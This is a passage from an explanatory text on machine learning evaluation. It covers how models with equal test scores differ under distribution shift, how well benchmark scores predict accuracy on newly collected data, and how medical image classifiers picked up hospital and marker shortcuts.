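where R = βD is the number of people one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. Suppose the early counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, which doubles them about every seven days. These three fits all match that growth:

| Days infected (D) | Transmission rate (β) | R | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 30% |

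The forecasts differ by a factor of five, and the fit with the lowest transmission rate has the highest peak. The fit a program returns can depend on its starting values. Testing the fits on held-out early counts would not help, because all three would pass. Counts from nearer the peak would distinguish them, but would come too late to be much use for planning. A separate measurement of how long people stay infected would show right away which fit is correct.

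### Equally good predictors and three kinds of stress test

The same idea applies to any trained model. The near-optimal set contains every predictor whose average error on the training source is within some small ε of the lowest that any available predictor can reach. It resembles the set of low-error rules that Lee and colleagues describe. In the epidemic example, it contains every pair of β and D with the right growth rate. A developer can use a held-out test to check that a model belongs to the set, but not to determine which member it is.

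D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test to distinguish models with equal test scores. A stratified test scores a model separately on subgroups of the data, such as patients with different skin types. A shifted test uses inputs from a different distribution, such as blurred photographs or scans from a new camera. A contrastive test uses matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as a sentence with "he" changed to "she", and checks whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. Sometimes this requires only a judgement about whether the change should matter, not the right answer for each input.

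Training with different random seeds samples different models from the near-optimal set. If a behaviour varies a lot from seed to seed, the data and training procedure have not determined it.

### Fifty image classifiers

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet photographs. They then tested the copies on strongly corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs showing objects in unusual positions and settings.

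| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The standard deviation of the models' scores was about 22 times as large on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. D'Amour and Heller describe the variation on some corruptions as orders of magnitude larger, which is true of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) but overstates how far apart the scores were. On ObjectNet and on brightened pictures, the standard deviation was only two or three times as large as on ordinary pictures, so the seed mattered little there.

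The spread on pixelated pictures is too large to be sampling noise. Each corrupted test set has 50,000 pictures, so at 20% accuracy the sampling noise in a score has a standard deviation of at most 0.18 percentage points.

A model that did well on one corruption didn't necessarily do well on another, so a developer could pick the seed that performs best on pixelated images and still get a model that performs badly on blurred ones. D'Amour and Heller report a similar pattern for a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, even though only the seed of the final training stage, fine-tuning, varied.

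### Medicine, language and genetics

One of the two research systems in the medical experiments uses photographs of the retina to detect eye damage caused by diabetes. The researchers trained ten versions with different seeds and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on the new camera than one would expect from their scores on familiar cameras.

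The other system recognises common skin conditions. Ten versions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on patients of a given skin type varied. This evidence is weaker, partly because the skin-type groups are small, and scores from fewer patients are noisier even if the models are equally good. A group with a hundredth of the patients has about ten times the sampling noise. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this and found that part of the variation between skin types was consistent with noise. Some patients may also be in the wrong group, because trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs, according to D'Amour and Heller.

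For text, the researchers made 100 language models by pretraining BERT five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The tasks included working out whom a pronoun refers to and judging how similar two sentences are. To measure gender stereotyping, the researchers varied the person's gender or the occupation in the sentences and checked how closely the models' answers followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The models did about equally well on the ordinary tests, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. A company that checked one model for this bias could not assume that the result would hold after retraining.

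The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic variants rather than the seed. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait, in this case the pressure inside the eye, by adding up the small effects of many variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant can stand in for several others, and the choice among them is often arbitrary. The researchers built 1,000 scores by making these choices at random. The scores predicted about equally well in the population they were built on, but their accuracy varied more in another population. This makes sense because the variants that people inherit together differ between populations, so a stand-in that works in one may not work in the other.

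In another experiment, models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records performed similarly but differed in how much they relied on physiological measurements versus signs of how the hospital operates. A change in hospital routine could therefore affect some of these models much more than others.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found the largest variation of this kind in a language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which word overlap usually signals entailment. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer.

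The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were labeled correctly by every copy and 526 incorrectly by every copy, so the copies looked much like a single model.

They performed very differently on HANS, the test with equal numbers of pairs that agree and conflict with the overlap rule. The table gives results for some of the conflicting pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

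| What the hypothesis does | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Turns the object into the subject and a noun after a preposition into the object | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Turns two joined objects into subject and object | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Misreads a passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Each row is based on 1,000 pairs, so sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. The standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17 points, so noise can't explain the differences between copies. The original HANS result, in which BERT scored 0% on these pairs, came from one training run. A different seed could have given 66%, and a reader might then have concluded that BERT had partly learned the difference between subject and object.

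On the passive sentences, by contrast, every copy failed. No copy did well on the conflicting overlap pairs as a whole either, with scores ranging from 5% to 55%. The seed determined how strongly a copy followed the overlap rule, but every copy followed it to some extent.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many low points of the error, all about equally attractive, and that small accidents decide which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later result that fits this explanation. Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 copies into basins, where two networks share a basin if one can move between their weights without the error rising much. The copies that did relatively well on the overlap pairs lay in one basin and those that failed badly lay in another, so the split corresponds to two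 distinct solutions.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Two copies of a model often differ by a percentage point on an ordinary test too. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) asked whether such differences are meaningful. Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

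Jordan then split the test set in half. If some seeds produced better models, runs that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Retraining the network many times and keeping the top scorer would have gained almost nothing.

The reason is that the networks' errors were nearly independent. Some pictures are hard, and each run gets a hard picture right or wrong almost as if by tossing a biased coin. For a test set of n pictures, where run after run gets picture i wrong with frequency εᵢ, independent tosses would give the accuracy a variance of

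(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate that the true accuracies, as measured on an unlimited test set, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Real differences between training runs were larger when the test data came from a different source. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer network on ImageNet and applied the same correction for noise. The true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. At 0.257, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by more than a point. Two other shifted test sets also showed far more real variation than the ordinary one. These results support the central finding of D'Amour and colleagues with many more models and a better treatment of noise.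 They also show that the effect can be modest, since a one-point difference is small compared with those on HANS. Jordan did not determine why the variation appears under a shift.

Training the same model repeatedly doesn't always produce equal test scores either. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the smaller version behaved like the image networks, with a true standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs. For the larger version, the figure was 2.08 points even on data from the training source, because its training was unstable. In that case, rerunning the training and keeping the best model does help, and an ordinary held-out test is enough to identify it.

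### Equal scores for different reasons

Models with similar accuracy can also rely on different inputs for the same data. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small networks, differing only in their starting weights, for each of five financial datasets. The tasks included predicting who would fail to repay a loan. The networks were similarly accurate, but methods that list the most influential inputs for a decision could give different lists for different networks. For the same rejected applicant, the main factor might be income in one network and existing debt in another. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the explanations more consistent.

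The experiment probably overstates how much networks vary in ordinary practice. Ley and colleagues left out weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that restrain a network during training, because these might have made the networks more alike. Also, lists of influential inputs only approximate what a network computes.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 patients to predict whether men treated for prostate cancer would be alive ten years later. Their models combined many decision trees. The team surveyed five clinicians about which features should only ever lower the chance of survival as they increase, with everything else fixed, and settled on nine, including age and tumour stage.

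A model trained in the usual way on 68,345 patients broke these expectations, because at some points its predicted survival rose as the cancer stage or the level of a tumour marker increased. The researchers then trained a second model that was constrained never to do this. For both models, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor received a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen non-survivor was 0.77. The constraints did not measurably lower this score, so it gave no reason to prefer either model.

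They repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The constrained model scored better only with 100 or 200 patients. The gap between the two models' predictions for individual patients shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off before reaching zero. Six clinicians then looked at how the two models had reached their predictions, without knowing how the models differed. The more the models differed for a patient, the more apparent the difference was to the clinicians.

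This comparison shows that a large dataset and a good score did not settle a medically important question, and that clinicians could supply the missing requirement. It compared two training procedures, so it provides little evidence about random seeds. Both models were tested on patients from the same database, so it also doesn't show that the constrained model would be more accurate at another hospital. The clinicians' expectations could even be wrong for some group of patients.

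There is less evidence about how seeds affect large language models, because pretraining a model many times is expensive. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models with different seeds, and the models' writing differed detectably, but that doesn't show whether they differ in how well they handle new tasks.

### When every model loses the same amount

When accuracy falls on new data, part of the fall can be shared by all the models and part can differ between them. In the ImageNet experiment, the shared part was much larger. Average accuracy fell by 56 points on pixelated pictures. If the 50 scores followed a bell curve, the best model would have scored about 5 points above the average and still lost about 50. On ObjectNet, average accuracy fell by 50 points, and the seed made almost no difference. On the swapped sentences in HANS, however, changing the seed could move a model from complete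 failure to better than guessing.

If every model loses the same amount on new data, the ordinary test still ranks them correctly, and retraining with another seed won't help. If the loss varies, developers can't use the ordinary test to choose a model, but they can use a stress test, at least for the behaviour it measures. They also have to repeat the stress test after every retraining, because the new model may fail even if the old one passed and the data and code haven't changed.

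Variation between seeds also makes comparisons between methods unreliable. When scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 17 points, as they do for the swapped sentences, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 24 points. One method could easily appear 20 points better by luck. Averaging ten runs of each method would reduce that 24 points to about 8.

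If all the models fail in the same way, that does not prove that the training data forced the failure. With the thousand cows and camels, every seed may lead to the ground rule if the ground is easier to learn than the animal. Retraining with new seeds would then not reveal that the data also allow a rule based on the animal. Changing the type of network might reveal it, as it would have for the stars and moons.

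## How well does a benchmark score predict accuracy on newly collected data?

Researchers have collected new test images for old benchmarks and scored existing models on them. The models that did best on the old images usually did best on the new ones too. This is the strongest evidence that benchmark scores predict how models rank on new data, but the result depends on how the new data differ from the old.

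### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, so some of their progress might have been adaptation to those particular images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same source collection, and two of the researchers did the labeling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. As in the original project, crowd workers picked the photographs that showed a given object, here from grids of 48.

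On newly collected images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet models. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point, too small to explain the drops. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model came third, tied with the top model to one decimal place.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. If researchers had just adapted their models to the old images, the latest models would have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptation was an unlikely cause of the drops in accuracy, although they couldn't exclude a form of it that produced the same drop in every model.

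They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. As a measure of difficulty they used selection frequency, the share of workers who picked a photograph as showing the object. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
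| At random from those with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions by hand, so the 14-point change in average accuracy came from the choice of filter alone. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published since AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the field's rapid progress.

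### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

The first version was meant to be as difficult as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy on it to noise in the selection frequencies, since only about ten workers had judged each photograph.

Suppose every photograph is either clear, so that 90% of all workers would pick it, or doubtful, so that 50% would. Clear photographs make up 90% of the original test set, which its makers had already filtered, but only 30% of the raw Flickr pool. If eight out of ten workers picked a photograph, it has a 98% chance of being clear if it came from the original set, but a 65% chance if it came from the pool. The measured frequency is 80% in both cases, but the expected true frequency is 89% for the photograph from the original set and 76% for the one from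 the pool. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore makes the new test harder, even though the measurements are too high as often as they are too low.

Recht and colleagues had measured average frequencies of 71% for the old photographs and 73% for the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues showed photographs from both test sets to 40 workers each and measured 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly, but the old photographs now had the higher average.

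They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true frequencies had matched. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. Two other methods gave larger drops: 5.7 points using the 40 judgements without further correction, and 4.6 using a standard bias correction. By all three estimates, more than half of the original drop came from the matching procedure.

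The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that models fail on new images of the same difficulty. It still shows that models lose a lot of accuracy on photographs that people find less clear. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues found that people had no significant trouble with the new images that were hardest for models.

### ObjectNet

A rebuilt test set still reflects most of the habits of the people who took the original photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid those habits by paying nearly 6,000 crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. The researchers chose at random among four kinds of room, three camera angles and 50 object orientations. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object. For nearly all the objects, workers saw no example picture, because one might have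 led them to choose typical-looking objects.

The finished test, ObjectNet, has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs of those 113 kinds than on ImageNet's. The networks that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores showed no sign of narrowing. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects.

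Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the three factors they varied, which were room, object orientation and camera angle. They report that one network's accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between orientations and 15 between camera angles. These figures probably exaggerate the effects, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging. They had only about 41 photographs of each kind of object per room, and the network was right on 29% of photographs overall. With so few photographs, the best and worst of four rooms would differ by roughly 13 to 15 points by chance alone.

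A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the difficulty isn't superficial. When the researchers retrained the network's last layer on eight ObjectNet photographs of each kind, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. Similar training had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. Even 64 photographs of each kind brought it only to 50%. (The licence forbids training on ObjectNet, and the researchers made a single exception for this test.)

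Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, found a problem with comparing accuracy on ImageNet and ObjectNet. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show several but count only one as the right answer, so a model that correctly names the table under a teapot gets no credit. Borji drew a box around the intended object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and tested several networks on only the contents of the box.

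On cropped ObjectNet photographs, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results for whole photographs. The second comparison is fairer because it uses the same code for both. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet, and Borji concluded that even a 25-point gain over the best published results would not close the gap. But cropping removes the background, removes other objects and enlarges the intended one all at once, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop came from shortcuts. Borji also noted that many ObjectNet photographs are hard for people to recognize.

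### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how widely a model's accuracy on held-out data from its training source predicts its accuracy on data from another source. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to the best networks of the time, and plotted each as a point, with the first accuracy on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis.

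The points lie close to a straight line if both axes use a probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches out the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The line is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + offset.

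Some of the results from Recht and colleagues look quite different on this scale:

| Model | Old test | New test | Points lost | Probit units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, older network (VGG) | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, no deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
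| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest of the three models lost four times as many percentage points of accuracy as the best, but in probit units all three fell by nearly the same amount. The best model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's less than doubled. The better models lost fewer points mainly because they made fewer errors to begin with, so their smaller drops are not good evidence that they are more robust.

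Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill s, and the chance that the model gets the image right is Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Only s differs between models, so their accuracies on any two test sets lie on a straight line on the probit scale. If both sets have the same spread of difficulties, the slope is 1 and the harder set lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount on that scale, much as happened on CIFAR-10.

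This explanation assumes that the same images are hard for all models, which is false when some models use shortcuts. For example, a cow on a beach is hard to classify for a model that relies on the ground, but easy for one that relies on the animal itself.

The line fit standard image benchmarks very closely. Its R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models on another replication of that test, and 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the images from Recht and colleagues. Miller and colleagues also varied the models' size, how long they trained and how much of the CIFAR-10 training set they used, from 1% to 80%. The models' accuracies changed but stayed on the line. Training on more data from the same source therefore improved accuracy on new data only as much as the ordinary test score would predict.

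Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the relationship. Networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the old and new CIFAR-10 tests than models trained on CIFAR-10. Two versions of CLIP, which were trained on images and captions, lay slightly above the usual line. But ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the same line as models trained only on CIFAR-10.

These results cover models published up to 2021, and the original ObjectNet and ImageNet replication results stop at 2018, so they don't show how far current models would drop on the same tests.

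### Satellites, wildlife cameras and tissue slides

The WILDS collection contains datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. One of them, FMoW, consists of satellite images. Models are trained on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and they are scored by their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. Across 162 models, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984 between the ordinary score and this worst-region accuracy, so the ordinary score predicted even the worst region's accuracy well.

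In iWildCam, another WILDS dataset, models identify the animal in a picture from an automatic camera. The test pictures come from cameras that were not in the training data, the same kind of shift as in the experiment by Beery and colleagues, where the error rate doubled at new sites. R² was 0.881 for 66 models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch. The ordinary score was therefore a much poorer guide for the models trained from scratch, with the line leaving almost half the variation unexplained.

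The pretrained models also followed a different line from the others, which did not happen with the satellite images. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles may prepare a network for unfamiliar wildlife cameras. That variety would help little with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead.

Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue slides in which the test slides come from a new hospital, showed no clear linear relationship between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Models that were right on 95% of slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. Large differences remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model, so variation between random seeds does not fully explain the spread.

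Artificial changes to images could also weaken the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original test images and their accuracy on the changed ones. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.44. When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.93.

They proved for a simple case that a line appears when the new data shift in a random direction unrelated to what the models learned. With thousands of input features, such a shift hardly affects any particular model's rule. But reversing a shortcut changes a feature that some of the models rely on, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a line in that case.

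Robustness to artificial changes does not reliably predict accuracy on new data either. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that models that were robust to artificial changes, such as added noise, often had little or no advantage on photographs that differed in natural ways.

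### When a better score goes with worse results

A model with a higher held-out score can even be less accurate on new data, as happened when some of the cows and camels looked tiny in the distance.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared accuracy at familiar and new hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset. They took ten networks pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each network 100 times, using different seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate at the hospitals in the training data tended to be less accurate at the new one.

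Accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied little among these versions, which made the trend hard to see. The researchers therefore also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features, and these covered a much wider range of accuracies. Higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals went with higher accuracy at the new one up to a point, and with lower accuracy beyond it.

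Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because of the models they chose to compare. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, a vertical line replaced the falling trend, meaning that models with equal scores at the familiar hospitals scored differently at the new one.

They also found trade-offs of varying strength on four of five other datasets. These experiments used only standard training methods, so they are more relevant to ordinary practice than the 24 deliberately different classifiers. On Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers, stopping training at the best held-out accuracy would often have missed the model that scored best on the shifted data.

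In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many input features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make accuracy on new data fall as benchmark accuracy rises. For linear classifiers, they prove a minimum for the error on new data under these conditions.

### The same models on a different line

The choice of new data can by itself determine whether the line rises or falls. For example, three models might rely on a shortcut to different degrees. The table gives their accuracy on aligned examples, conflicting examples, and three mixtures of the two.

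| Reliance on the shortcut | Aligned | Conflicting | Training source (95% aligned) | New data (90% aligned) | New data (50% aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Some | 95% | 70% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Heavy | 99% | 40% | 96.1% | 93.1% | 69.5% |

The model that relies most on the shortcut ranks first on the first set of new data, as it did on the training source, but last on the second. When the shortcut still works on nearly all of a benchmark's examples, models that score higher on the ordinary test will therefore tend to score higher on the benchmark too, making the ordinary test look trustworthy. This is reasonable evidence that the ordinary test predicts accuracy on similar data, but not that the models have learned the intended rule.

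*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with three collections of coloured digits. In the first two, colour was linked to the label in the same direction, with strengths of 90% and 80%. In the third, the link had a strength of 90% but was reversed. Standard methods kept high accuracy on the first two collections but did badly on the third, a failure that tests on only the first two would have missed.

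Across the three imaginary models, average accuracy on the first set of new data rises from 90% to 93.1%, while accuracy on its conflicting examples falls from 90% to 40%. A close match between average accuracy on the benchmark and on new data therefore doesn't rule out poor accuracy on one group of examples.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, which an average score hides, varies between real datasets. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues trained networks in the standard way on two sets of medical records and scored subgroups of patients separately. On MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, average accuracy was 80.0% and worst-group accuracy was 72.1%. On an international registry of patients with acute heart disease, they were 95.1% and 93.3%.

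Scoring groups separately works only if someone knows which groups to score. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the medically important groups changed with new variants, vaccination, earlier infections and treatments. A model that did well on every group that doctors distinguished early in the pandemic could have failed on a group that emerged later.

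## What happened when medical image models were tested at other hospitals?

Hospitals differ in how common a disease is, which scanners they use, how technicians position and mark the images, and how far treatment has progressed before the scan. Any of these can leave a visible trace that correlates with the diagnosis. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube will detect the treated patients and miss the untreated ones, who most need a diagnosis. Labels also vary between hospitals. For large collections, a program usually extracts them from radiologists' reports, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention a possible disease.

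Most studies of these models report the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An internal test uses new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and an external test uses patients from other hospitals.

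### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network of Indiana hospitals. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on Mount Sinai images, one on NIH images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUCs.

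| Trained on | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Mount Sinai and NIH combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Both also scored a little lower in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to distinguish these drops from chance.

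The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test, although it did much worse within each hospital. The difference comes from comparing patients across hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, counting ties as half, therefore has an AUC of about

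(0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana exaggerates how much worse the network became at detecting pneumonia. Its AUC in Indiana was slightly higher than at Mount Sinai or NIH alone. Most of the fall occurred because the difference in disease rates between those two sites had inflated the internal score of 0.931.

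To test the effect of disease rates directly, the researchers built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rate at each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
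| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the internal test the more the rates differed. In Indiana, it did best when the rates were equal. Each Indiana figure is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, so their exact order could be due to chance, but the internal gains clearly did not carry over.

The network could use the hospital as a clue because hospitals were easy to recognise from their images. A separate network trained to identify the source was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its style differed between hospitals. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital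 with at least 95% confidence.

Training a model for use at one hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward group and 32.8% in the emergency group. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

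### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted that many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly, as grass and sand did for the cows and camels.

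They reproduced this setup with 112,120 negative images from NIH and 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites. They also built a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from the Valencia region of Spain. They left out some images, such as side views, before training. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on its held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. Networks trained on the Valencia images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset but badly on the first dataset. The Valencia positives and negatives came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

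DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost just as much performance. The researchers also considered whether the labels meant different things in the two datasets. Images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. But a gap remained even when they counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

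To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left/right markers, arrows or edges of the image. The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) to redraw negative images as positive and positive images as negative. The GANs changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also changed the markers and edges.

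Neither method proves that a marker changes the diagnosis, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds by more than the marker swap did, and only about four raised the negative image's odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, also raised the odds.

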